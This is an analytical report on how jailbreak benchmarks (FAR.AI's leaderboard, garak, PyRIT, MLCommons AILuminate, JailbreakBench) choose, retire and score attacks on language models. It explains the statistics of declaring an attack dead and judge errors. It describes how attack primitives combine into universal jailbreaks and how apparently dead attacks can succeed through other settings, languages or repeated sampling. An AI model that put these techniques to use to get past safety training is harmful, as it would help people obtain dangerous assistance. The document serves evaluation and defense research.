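For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested whether leading models would help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons or with cyberattacks. The researchers expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, because companies patch prompts that circulate widely, so they wrote new prompts using the same underlying mechanisms.

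Their collection has 67 building blocks, which they call primitives. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request on their own, while the others add things such as a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message. Even with restrictions on how primitives can be combined, there are more than 100 million combinations, so the team had to choose which to test.

The researchers built two pools. A computer drew 1,000 combinations at random for the first, so weak building blocks stayed in the test. An experienced red-teamer put together 500 combinations for the second and left out blocks they expected to perform poorly. Both pools covered the 23 main strategies about equally. The researchers counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of harm.

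| Model | Universal jailbreaks in the random pool (1,000) | Universal jailbreaks in the expert pool (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's choices made the test far more effective against the two vulnerable models, but the random pool was enough to show that they were vulnerable and ranked them in the same order. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five areas of harm, the success rates from the two pools had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

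Keeping the weak building blocks in the random pool also let the researchers check the expert's judgement. For each block, they compared the success rates of combinations with and without it. They highlight five blocks that were in the random pool but not in the expert's, and all five made little difference to the success rate or reduced it. This kind of comparison is much better evidence for dropping an attack than its age or reputation.

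A block with no average benefit might still be useful in a particular case, because the researchers found that some techniques help against one model or in one area of harm and do little elsewhere. The test also provides little evidence about which blocks are useless against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, since no combination became a universal jailbreak on either.

To save money, Timm and colleagues first try each combination on a small sample of requests and drop those that do badly. They decide separately for each model and area of harm, so an attack that fails on Claude Fable 5 can still go forward against Grok 4.5. In garak, by contrast, a probe has the same tier whatever model the user is testing.

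### Archives and renewable benchmarks

Some academic benchmarks keep old attacks as a research record. *JailbreakBench* (2024) archives jailbreak prompts so that later researchers can reproduce earlier results. It accepts any kind of attack, and its creators plan to adapt it as new ones appear. Its stated principles are reproducibility, extensibility and accessibility, none of which calls for removing an attack that no longer works. According to Maple and colleagues, releasing the prompts is a condition of submission.

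Many jailbreak studies use the harmful requests from HarmBench. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), HarmBench's jailbreak prompts have been available in the research archive Zenodo since February 2024, so researchers can rerun them on a new model even if current evaluations no longer include them. But developers can also train on them, as with any public prompts.

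StrongREJECT focuses on how to score responses. Maple and colleagues explain that it measures whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. An attack that produces only a vague, useless reply scores low, so it could now seem obsolete even if a judge that looks only for refusals had counted it as a success.

*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) uses existing attacks to generate many prompts, then keeps only a highly effective subset for its benchmark, whereas an archive would keep them all. The best selection method reached 81.8% effectiveness, compared with 53.1% for a simple baseline. Another was less effective, at 73.3%, but was the best at distinguishing between models. When nearly every prompt works on nearly every model, the scores are too similar to be useful, which is the reverse of the saturation problem with old jailbreaks.

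Generating new prompts makes it harder for developers to train on the test, and selecting those that work against current models gives a clear basis for leaving a prompt out. But this selection tends to remove the prompts that models already block. If a later model lost one of those defences, the new benchmark might not include the prompt that would reveal the loss.

The table compares how these projects decide which attacks to leave out or give less attention.

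| Project | Who decides | Evidence or reason given | What remains accessible |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA's developers set the defaults, and users can override them | A tier 9 label that covers several reasons, with no test results attached | The prompts, settings and code |
| PyRIT (Microsoft) | Microsoft sets the defaults, and users choose by name or tag | Labels such as "easy" or "light" | Templates and techniques, on request |
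| promptfoo (Promptfoo) | Users decide whether to add the templates | Newer techniques that the templates do not cover | Templates, on request |
| MLCommons v1.0 (Maple and colleagues) | The MLCommons team | Failure to transfer to "modern" models, invalid prompts or judge problems, with no published minimum success rate | Average category results for the public, and full records for authorised reviewers |
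| FAR.AI leaderboard (Timm and colleagues) | The researchers, with one expert choosing the smaller pool | Patching of public prompts, expert experience and measured effects on success | Weak techniques remain in the random pool |
| *JailbreakBench* | Researchers submit attacks, and the archive accepts any kind | No removal rule among its stated principles | Archived attack prompts |

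## How much testing it takes to call an attack dead

Maintainers rarely say how often an attack has to fail before they treat it as dead. The number matters because an attack can fail every time in a small test and still work often enough to be useful. A larger test can also mislead if the judge overlooks successes or the tester runs the attack badly.

### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose an attack has the same probability *p* of succeeding on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no successes can't conclude that *p* is zero, because a small *p* would often produce the same result. But a large *p* would make so many failures in a row unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is exactly 5%:

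(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Attempts, all of which failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Approximation, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

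By default, garak sends each prompt five times. A prompt that fails all five times could still work almost half the time, though that figure is a poor approximation with so few attempts.

The bound is an upper limit on the success rate, not an estimate of it. An attack that fails 50 times in a row may never work at all, but an attack that works 1% of the time also has a 61% chance of failing all 50 attempts. If maintainers reviewed 20 attacks that each worked 1% of the time, about 12 would show no successes in 50 attempts.

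### What a low rate means for a persistent attacker

Under the same assumptions, an attacker who makes *k* attempts has this chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success rises to about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400.

Franco recorded 17 successes in 46,956 static attack attempts on Claude Fable 5, a rate of 0.036%. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent tries, and an even chance in 1,900. Sending prepared prompts takes little effort, although a provider might notice and block someone who sent that many.

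The two formulas also imply that a tester needs many more attempts than the attacker. If the true success rate is at the 95% upper bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the tester did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so 50 failures provide little assurance about the next 50 attempts. To be 95% confident that an attacker with *k* tries has at most a 10% chance of success, the tester needs about 28*k* attempts that all fail. For an attacker with 100 tries, that is about 2,840 attempts.

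### When attempts are not independent

Real attempts are seldom independent. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* includes 46,956 attempts, made by putting each of 7,826 harmful requests into six disguises. A model that refuses a request in one disguise is probably more likely to refuse it in another, so the six results provide less information than six unrelated ones would.

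Treating attempts that share a request as independent makes the upper bound on the attack's success rate too low. Suppose a tester tries 50 requests, each in six disguises, and all 300 attempts fail. If the six results for each request always agreed, the tester would have only 50 independent results, and the bound would be about 6% instead of 1%. In practice, the correct bound would probably lie between the two.

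The formula for repeated attempts can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the 0.036% rate came from a few combinations of request and disguise that always work, and the rest never do. An attacker who picked one combination at random and sent it 1,000 times would have only a 0.036% chance of success, compared with about 30% for one who picked a new combination at random each time. An attacker who learned from the refusals, or copied a working prompt from a forum, could do even better.

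*New Report* (2026), guidance on AI testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. In one example, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. The models answered repeated questions more consistently on one task than on the other, but their performance on that task varied more from question to question.

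Repeating a jailbreak on one harmful request shows how reliably the model refuses that request, but reveals little about others. A tester limited to 300 attempts would usually learn more about the attack in general from 300 different requests than from 300 repeats of one, though a few repeats help to show how much the replies vary.

### Different replies to the same prompt

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how much the replies vary. They combined 33 jailbreak techniques with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, then collected ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models. A language model scored every reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully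 helpful with the harmful request).

Most prompts got the same score all ten times. But for about a quarter, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.75, and for nearly one in five, the scores ranged from 0 to 1. Some of this variation may come from the judge, a language model that can score similar replies differently. Even so, a tester who collected one reply per prompt could easily have recorded a failure for a prompt that sometimes works completely.

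*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a more extreme example. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Meta's Llama 2-7B. When they collected one reply to each, all three of their judges counted zero successes. They then collected 100 replies to each request at the default setting of Ollama, a popular program for running open models. This time, the strictest judge in this experiment found at least one harmful reply to 25 of the 50 requests. One researcher who read the replies informally put the figure at about 42%, or 21 requests.

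This is consistent with the first result. If each reply had a 0.7% chance of being harmful, about half of the requests would produce at least one harmful reply in 100 tries each, but a single round of 50 replies would usually include none. Some testers turn off the randomness in the model's replies to make their results easier to repeat, which can hide these occasional failures.

In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) also found that testing only one reply per prompt underestimates how often jailbreaks succeed. They collected up to five replies per prompt from several small models and concluded that about three capture most of the harmful behaviour they could observe. Three may be enough for a weak model, but it is far too few to declare an attack dead. An attack that works 1% of the time has only a 3% chance of succeeding at least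 once in three tries. Luo and Gowda note that their estimates become unstable when successes are rare.

### Judges that miss successes

The upper bound holds only if the judge recognises every success. If it recognises only a share *s* of them, zero recorded successes in *n* attempts gives a bound of about 3 ÷ (*n* × *s*). The MLCommons judge passed 16.4% of harmful responses as safe when Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels, so *s* is 0.836. With that judge, 300 attempts with no recorded success would give a bound of 1.2% instead of 1%.

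This correction is small, but it works only if the judge is about as accurate on the attack in question as it is overall. Some judges miss nearly every success from a particular kind of attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports results on three small models for DeepInception, an attack that hides requests in fiction. A trained classifier found no successes in 150 cases, which would normally put an upper bound of 2% on the success rate. A language model using a detailed scoring guide found 56 successes, or 37%. The researchers had no independent labels to show which judge was right, but anyone relying on the classifier alone would have called the attack dead on all three models.

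The opposite error can make a dead attack look as if it still works. The same study tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes out of 150, while the language model judge counted four. For one of the models tested, the researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

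Collecting more replies makes such false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and these errors are independent, it will record at least one success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 replies to each, even if the attack never works. A tester who makes thousands of attempts therefore needs to check the apparent successes by hand or with a better judge. But this check won't find successes that the first judge missed. Franco's five-model panel reviewed only the replies that an initial scorer had flagged, so the 17 successes don't include any that the scorer missed.

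In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much garak's results depend on its judges. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models from Mistral, Cohere and OpenAI, and saved about 23,000 prompt-reply pairs. Garak's own judges, most of which follow fixed rules, scored each reply, and then xAI's Grok-4.1 scored the same replies.

The two sets of judgments differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six of those. In one category, which tests whether models go along with false claims, they differed on 97%. The attacks and replies were identical, so the disagreement came entirely from the judges.

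Erez and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 independently judge the replies in the 22 unstable categories to estimate whether garak's judges or Grok-4.1 was more accurate. GPT-5.2 agreed with garak's judges 72% of the time and with Grok-4.1 89% of the time. For the DAN attacks, it agreed with them 65.7% and 92.3% of the time, respectively. These percentages don't separate missed successes from false alarms, so we can't tell from them whether garak made DAN look more or less effective than it was.

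GPT-5.2 is also an imperfect standard, although it agreed with the paper's first author on 93% of a sample of 200 replies. A second person might have judged the less clear cases differently. In four of the 22 categories, garak's own judges agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than the language model Grok-4.1 did.

Having Grok-4.1 judge every reply added $5.25 to the cost of a scan. At that price, maintainers could reasonably have a second judge assess the saved replies before they retire an attack. They could also have people label a sample, including some replies that both judges counted as failures.

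### A judge that changed under a benchmark

An attack's measured success rate can also fall because the judge has changed. The best-documented example comes from research on offensive language. In 2017 Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched Perspective API, a free online service that rates how toxic a text is, and many researchers began using it to judge the output of language models.

Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored old text with Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, starting with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 prompts that its creators had scored by September 2020. In February 2023, Perspective rated 11,676 of the prompts as toxic, down from 21,744. The prompts had not changed, but Jigsaw had retrained the service.

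The team then rescored saved output from 37 language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark that Stanford researchers maintain. HELM had been active for only about six months, but on its main toxicity measure, 13 models got a different score and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd with the same output.

Anyone who compared an old model's 2020 toxicity scores with a new model's 2023 scores would have seen a drop even if the two models behaved identically, because the scoring tool had changed. A jailbreak suite has the same problem if it keeps old success rates but judges new replies with an updated model. To find out whether the attack or the judge has changed, evaluators can save the old replies and rescore them with the same judge they use for the new ones.

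Researchers who used Perspective could not choose to stay with an older version. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and criticised Jigsaw for retraining it without version numbers or a record of changes. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to check an old score by running the text again. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which preserve part of the record but can't be used to score new text.

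Jailbreak evaluators who use commercial language models as judges could face the same problem when a provider updates or withdraws a model. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this because evaluators can keep an exact copy.

### Other ways a working attack can look dead

Testers can also get a long run of failures by choosing the wrong settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested an attack that disguises requests in an invented code. They tried 36 combinations of settings on the same 100 harmful requests. Against Mistral-7B, 15 combinations produced no successes, which would normally suggest a success rate below 3%. The best combination succeeded 81% of the time, and every request succeeded with at least one of the 36.

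The results also depended on the model. Against Llama-3.1-8B, no single combination succeeded on more than 17% of requests, but together the combinations succeeded on 43%. Settings tuned to older models, like those in the MLCommons suite, could therefore make a working attack appear to fail on a new model. Testers can run a small search for better settings on the new model before they conclude that an attack has failed.

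The amount of searching matters as well. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt succeeded on 64% of requests with five separate searches but only 16% with one. Skill matters too. Timm and colleagues found that their expert's combinations outperformed random ones on every model. Testers should therefore report how much effort they put in and, if possible, how the success rate changed with more effort.

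A faulty copy of an attack may fail on every model. The simplest check is to run the copy on an old model that the original researchers broke and see whether it works. If it doesn't, the fault may lie in the code, the settings or the judge, and failures on newer models are very weak evidence that the attack is dead. This check requires access to the old model, which is easier to guarantee if its weights are public.

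Even a correct copy can fail because the target model doesn't understand the disguise. Testers can check this by putting a harmless request in the same disguise. If the model answers it normally, its refusal of the harmful version is better evidence that the attack no longer works on it. If it misunderstands the harmless request, a more capable successor might understand both versions and be more vulnerable to the attack. If it understands the harmless request but refuses it, it may be reacting to the style of the prompt, as GPT-3.5 did with the DAN prompts.

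A filter outside the model can also stop an attack by blocking the prompt or withholding the reply. This protects users of that service, but the same model may be available elsewhere without the filter. Testers should record errors and missing replies separately from refusals and, where the provider allows it, test the model with and without its filters. In one of Franco's adaptive attacks, Fable 5 gave no reply to about 44% of attempts, and the attack's success rate was almost twice as high among the attempts it answered as among all attempts.

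Testing more models helps only if they differ enough. Angell and colleagues compared every pair of their 20 models and found that when two models represent ordinary text in similar ways, a prompt's strength against one is a good predictor of its success against the other. Failures on five closely related models may therefore provide little more evidence than failures on one. A better test would include models from several developers and at least one model known to be vulnerable.

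An attack that fails in English may work in another language, where the model may have had less safety training. Machine translation is a cheap way to start, but it can garble the attack, and the judge may also be less accurate in that language. The most reliable check is to have fluent speakers review a sample of the translated prompts and label the replies.

### What a claim of death should state

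A claim that an attack is dead should include enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The table lists the minimum detail needed, with an invented example.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions, how the tester reached them, and any filters | Two named models through their public interfaces, with standard filters |
| Dates | When the tests ran | 3–7 November 2026 |
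| Attempts | Number of requests, prompts and replies, with successes for each model | One prompt applied to 300 different requests, one reply each; no successes on either model; upper bound about 1% if the results are independent |
| Judge | Version, definition of success, and accuracy on this kind of reply | A fixed open-weight model that caught 46 of 50 successes labelled by people |
| Configuration | Code version, language, randomness and attack settings, including those that failed | English, default randomness, original wording; the same code still works on an older model |

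This example would support retiring one English prompt against two models, but not calling the whole technique dead, because the tester never reworded the prompt. Allowing for successes the judge missed would also raise the bound slightly, to about 1.1%.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends a fuller record that includes every prompt and reply, failed calls, retries and any output the judge could not interpret. Maintainers of private suites could publish the information in the table, with any untested model marked "not run", and keep the rest for auditors.

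## How removing attacks changes the reported score

Removing an attack can change a model's reported score even if the model stays the same. Removing one that never worked raises the average attack success rate, which makes the model look less safe. If the removed attack works on a later version, the trimmed suite will miss it, and that version may look safer than it is.

### A suite of ten attacks

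Suppose a suite has ten equally weighted attacks. Seven of them never succeed against a model, and the other three each succeed 30% of the time. The average ASR is (7 × 0% + 3 × 30%) ÷ 10, or 9%. If the maintainers remove the seven failed attacks, the same model's average rises to 30%.

The developer then releases a new version. The three remaining attacks now succeed 20% of the time, but one of the seven removed attacks works again, succeeding 40% of the time. The new version looks slightly worse when all ten attacks are counted, because the average rises from 9% to 10%, but much better when only the remaining three are counted, because their average falls from 30% to 20%.

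Keeping the dead attacks in the average hides how well the others work. Few readers would guess from a score of 9% that three attacks succeed almost a third of the time, and adding another 20 dead attacks would lower the score to 3%. Removing the dead attacks avoids this problem but hides any that start working again. The 20% score is correct for the three attacks in the trimmed suite, but that suite leaves out the most effective attack on the new version.

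Maintainers who keep every attack in the suite can still miss the return of an old one if they look only at the average. If the old attack had succeeded 25% of the time instead of 40%, the average would have fallen from 9% to 8.5%, because the improvement on the other three attacks would have outweighed the old attack's increase.

Comparing scores from before and after the removal is also misleading. The model would appear to have become more than twice as vulnerable, going from 9% for the old version to 20% for the new one, although all three remaining attacks had become less effective. Counting the seven missing attacks as zeros makes the suites the same size, but gives the new version an average of 6% when the true figure is 10%. Without testing those attacks, an evaluator knows only that the average for all ten is between 6%, if none of the seven work, and 76%, if they all work every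 time.

### Dilution in published results

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn published jailbreak papers into working code, then ran 30 attacks on ten models with the same judge throughout. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had an average attack success rate of 9.13%, and half of the attacks never succeeded against it. But two attacks, Mousetrap and RTS, succeeded 82% and 51.1% of the time, and together they account for almost half of the model's average.

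Without the 15 failed attacks, GPT-OSS-120B's average would double to about 18.3%, which is still a poor guide to a model that one attack breaks 82% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 29.5%. Six attacks on it never succeeded, and one succeeded 94% of the time. Removing the six failed attacks would raise its average to 36.9%. That is about twice GPT-OSS-120B's new average, compared with more than three times in the original results, but the two averages would no longer cover the same attacks.

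An attack with more attempts can also dilute the results more. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which covers the same tests as Franco's paper, attributes 97% of the successful jailbreaks of Fable 5 to three families of attack that use persuasion or feedback from the model. The static group disguises each request in six ways, so in an average over all attempts it would have six times the weight of a method that tried each request once.

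The tests of Fable 5.1 did not include the static group, so an average over all attempts would make Fable 5.1 look worse than Fable 5 partly because it faced fewer weak attacks. When the study compares the models by type of harm, it avoids this problem by using only the results from persuasion and tree search (an adaptive method that explores many rewordings), with the same number of attempts for each model.

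### How garak calculates its overall score

Garak can combine the results of a run into a single number called TBSA, which gives more weight to failures than an ordinary average does. According to garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, the calculation has six steps:

1. Garak grades the model from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on each combination of a probe and a detector. It gives one grade for the pass rate, which is 100% minus the ASR, and another for the Z-score, which compares the pass rate with those of other models.
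2. It keeps the lower of the two grades.
3. It separates the results by tier and ignores everything outside tiers 1 and 2.
4. It calculates the harmonic mean of the grades in each tier.
5. It averages the two tiers, giving tier 1 twice the weight of tier 2.
6. It rounds the result to one decimal place.

The harmonic mean *H* of *n* grades, and the final score, are:

*H* = *n* ÷ (1/*g*₁ + 1/*g*₂ + … + 1/*g*ₙ)

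TBSA = (2 × *H* for tier 1 + *H* for tier 2) ÷ 3

Suppose a model gets grade 3 on four tier 1 probes and grade 2 on a fifth, each probe has one detector, and the model's tier 2 mean is 3. The tier 1 mean is 5 ÷ (4/3 + 1/2), or 2.73, and the TBSA is 2.8. The table shows what happens if the maintainers remove three of the probes graded 3, and the next version of the model then falls to grade 1 on one of the removed probes.

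| Version and suite | Tier 1 grades | Tier 1 mean | TBSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, all five probes | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.73 | 2.8 |
| Old version, three probes removed | 3, 2 | 2.40 | 2.6 |
| New version, all five probes | 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 2.00 | 2.3 |
| New version, three probes removed | 3, 2 | 2.40 | 2.6 |

As with the ten attacks, trimming makes the old version look worse and then hides a new failure. The harmonic mean makes that failure more visible in the full suite, because it averages the new tier 1 grades to 2.0, while an ordinary average would be 2.4. But it can't prevent dilution in a large suite. If tier 1 had 100 grades of 3 and one fell to 1, the TBSA would drop from 3.00 to 2.96, which garak would round to 3.0.

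In *reporting*, leondz (2025), who proposed TBSA, recognised that the score depends on the mix of probes and detectors in each tier. The proposal suggests that a better score would balance groups of techniques and types of harm, instead of counting every combination of probe and detector equally. Removing a few near-copies from a large group would then have less effect on the total. The proposal also rejects reporting the score as a percentage, because 100% would suggest that a model was completely secure.

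TBSA won't change if a retired DAN prompt in tier 9 starts working again. If a user ran DAN 9.0 by name and it succeeded on every attempt, the model's failure would appear only in the detailed report, which garak's developers tell users to read instead of relying on TBSA.

### Why a blocked attack may earn only a middle grade

In the TBSA example, the probes that the maintainers removed had a grade of 3, which may seem low for attacks that no longer work. The reason is the Z-score. garak's *Calibration* explains that the developers run the probes on a set of reference models and calculate the mean and standard deviation of their pass rates. A new model's Z-score is:

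*Z* = (model's pass rate − reference mean) ÷ reference standard deviation

In garak, scores from −0.125 to +0.125 count as average and are labeled "competitive". Scores below −0.125 get a grade of 1 or 2, as do pass rates below 40%.

If every reference model blocks an attack every time, the reference mean is 100%. A new model that also blocks it every time has a Z-score of zero, so its relative grade is 3. Its pass rate should earn the top grade, but TBSA uses the lower of the two grades, so the model gets a 3. No model can get a higher grade on that attack, because a pass rate can't go above 100%.

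So removing dead attacks can also raise a model's TBSA. A model with tier 1 grades of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 and a tier 2 mean of 3 scores 3.2. If the three 3s come from attacks that every model blocks, dropping them raises the score to 3.7. Removing the same attacks could therefore raise the score of a model that resists the remaining attacks well and lower the score of one that resists them badly.

The Z-score can also make a dead attack very useful for detecting when it starts working again. When all the reference models have the same pass rate, the standard deviation is zero and the Z-score can't be calculated, so garak substitutes a small minimum. If that minimum were two percentage points, for example, a model that blocked 99 of 100 attempts would have a Z-score of −0.5 and a grade of 1 or 2. One successful attempt, or one error by the detector, would be enough to lower the grade.

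In May 2025, garak's reference data contained several probes with a mean pass rate of 100% and a standard deviation of zero. One was AutoDAN with stored prompts, when scored by a detector specific to DAN attacks. A second detector gave the same probe a mean pass rate of 67.1%. Maintainers would probably consider the attack saturated based on the first result but not the second.

### A changing set of reference models

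Garak's developers want the reference models to be recent and varied in size, with no more than two from any provider. But they recognise that frequently replacing these models makes results harder to compare. As the reference models improve, a new model needs a higher pass rate to get the same Z-score.

Even small changes to the reference data can change a model's relative grade. Between 22 and 27 May 2025, the developers recalculated the reference mean for variations on DAN 11.0 with the DAN detector, and it rose from 37.8% to 40.5%. A model with a pass rate of 45% would have had a Z-score of 0.16 with the old figures and 0.10 with the new ones. Its grade would have fallen from above average to average, although its answers were the same.

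The word "average" is also misleading for this probe. The standard deviation was about 46 percentage points, close to the largest possible for a mean of 40%. Most of the reference models must have blocked either nearly all of the attacks or very few, so hardly any may have had a pass rate near the average.

The documentation says that "No garak score is stable over time" and that this is intended. A model tested with the same settings but a newer version of garak will most likely get a lower TBSA. Newly added attacks and stronger reference models could both lower the score. Garak prints each TBSA with a checksum, a short code calculated from the details of the run. Scores with different checksums are not comparable.

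### MLCommons's two releases

MLCommons has published two sets of jailbreak results that look easy to compare. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced the benchmark's main measure, the Resilience Gap, with version 0.5:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate for plain requests − safe-response rate under attack

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports an average gap of 19.81 percentage points for the 39 text models in that release. The average in version 1.0, a year later, was 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the smaller number as direct evidence that models have become safer, because the models, harmful requests, attacks and judge all changed.

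The choice of models alone could account for much of the difference. Version 1.0 tested three smaller models, with an average gap of about 21 points, and five larger ones. The overall average was 7.57, so the larger models must have averaged about −0.5, which means attacks slightly reduced their rate of unsafe responses. With equal numbers of large and small models, the overall gap would have been about 10 points. The smaller models' average is close to the overall figure for version 0.5, although three models are too few to show that nothing had improved.

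Another reason for caution is that three of the larger models had negative gaps, meaning they did better under attack than without it. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that none of its 39 models did. Better defences are only one possible explanation for the change.

The choice of harmful requests affects the gap too. In version 1.0, plain requests for sexual content produced unsafe responses 20.31% of the time, and attacks reduced that to 17.67%. For violent crime, attacks raised the rate from 1.56% to 16.67%. The two rates under attack are one point apart, but the gaps are −2.64 and 15.11 points. A release with more requests about violent crime would therefore tend to have a larger gap, even if the attacks were equally effective.

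The grades don't solve the problem because they depend on a reference model. MLCommons divides each model's unsafe-response rate by the reference model's rate. A result between 0.5 and 1.5 is graded "Good", and one from 1.5 up to 3 is graded "Fair". The grade boundaries for version 0.5 imply a reference rate of about 15.4%, so a model at 10% would be "Good". If a later reference model had a rate of 6%, the same 10% would be only "Fair".

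Readers can't use the public results to compare the same model across both releases, because MLCommons did not name the models in version 0.5. Even if it had, a difference in scores could still come from the new attacks, requests or judge. To isolate the effect of the attacks, MLCommons would need to run both sets of attacks on the same models and requests and score the replies with one judge.

### Where survivorship bias enters

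Maintainers introduce survivorship bias when they use results from particular models to decide which attacks to keep. The remaining attacks worked on those models, so their average success rate doesn't describe attacks in general. It may not describe other models well either, because testing on different models would have led maintainers to keep different attacks.

In results from Fang and colleagues, an attack called JAIL-CON-CIT never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B but succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 100% on Qwen3-14B. Maintainers who tested only GPT-OSS-120B would remove one of the strongest attacks on the other two models.

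Selecting attacks that work on GPT-5.1 would hide a weakness in GPT-OSS-120B. Attacks that put the request into a formal structure, such as code, succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 but only 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. A suite made up of such attacks would make GPT-OSS-120B look almost invulnerable, even though Mousetrap, which uses a different mechanism, succeeded against it 82% of the time.

Published attacks are already a selected set, because researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works on the models they try. For 19 of the 30 attacks, the original result that Fang and colleagues tried to reproduce came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their own tests, GPT-4o had an average ASR of 74.5%. GPT-4o may simply be vulnerable, but some of the difference between it and GPT-OSS-120B could exist because researchers developed so many of the attacks against GPT-4o.

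The same bias can affect an attack's settings. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the gap for Qwen2.5-7B may be too large, because they used that model and two others to choose the settings.

Keeping only the attacks that succeeded in earlier tests can also make the next model seem to have improved when it hasn't. Suppose maintainers try 100 attacks 20 times each, and every attack has a true success rate of 5%. They keep those that succeed at least twice. About 26 will qualify by chance, with an average measured rate of about 12%. If the next model is equally vulnerable, the same attacks will succeed about 5% of the time, and the failure rate will appear to have fallen by more than half. Maintainers can avoid this by retesting the surviving attacks on the old model and using only the new results as the baseline.

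Which attacks maintainers keep also depends on how they measure success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of DeepInception and an attack that rewrites its prompts. Maintainers who wanted to keep only the stronger of the two would therefore choose differently depending on how they set up the attempts.

Testing later models can expose the bias, but only if evaluators still run the old attacks. A persuasion attack that sends a single message succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The second rate was within a percentage point of the rate for tree search, which uses far more attempts. An evaluator who had dropped the persuasion attack because it almost never worked on Fable 5 would have missed a fairly effective single-message attack on the next model.

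### Averages, worst cases and separate results

An evaluator can report the average success rate across all the attacks, the success rate of the strongest one, or a separate result for each. The table shows all three for the example with ten attacks.

| Report | All ten attacks, old → new version | Three remaining attacks, old → new version |
|---|---|---|
| Average ASR | 9% → 10% | 30% → 20% |
| Highest ASR of any attack | 30% → 40% | 30% → 20% |
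| Separate results | Seven at 0% and three at 30% → six at 0%, three at 20% and one at 40% | Three at 30% → three at 20% |

An average is useful if each attack's weight reflects how often people use it, but suites rarely have the data for that. Averaging scores from different kinds of tests is also questionable. Garak's user guide warns that its probes have no common scale and that comparing scores from different probes is not meaningful. A 10% success rate for an attack that extracts detailed instructions may be worse than a 50% rate for one that produces mild insults.

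Adding attacks that no longer work can't dilute the highest ASR. When the full suite is run, the highest ASR also makes the attack's return in the example obvious. But it can't reveal a returning attack that is missing from the suite, and it doesn't measure how many other attacks work.

Testing more attacks also makes a high result more likely by chance. If 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 10% and a tester tries each one 20 times, there is a 59% chance that at least one will appear to work 25% of the time or more. Testers should therefore retest the strongest attack before reporting its success rate.

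A stricter worst-case report records whether anyone can break the model, which is uninformative when every model can be broken. NIST describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, and at least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models. Hijacking an agent is a different problem from jailbreaking a chatbot, but enough attempts could make a jailbreak test equally uninformative.

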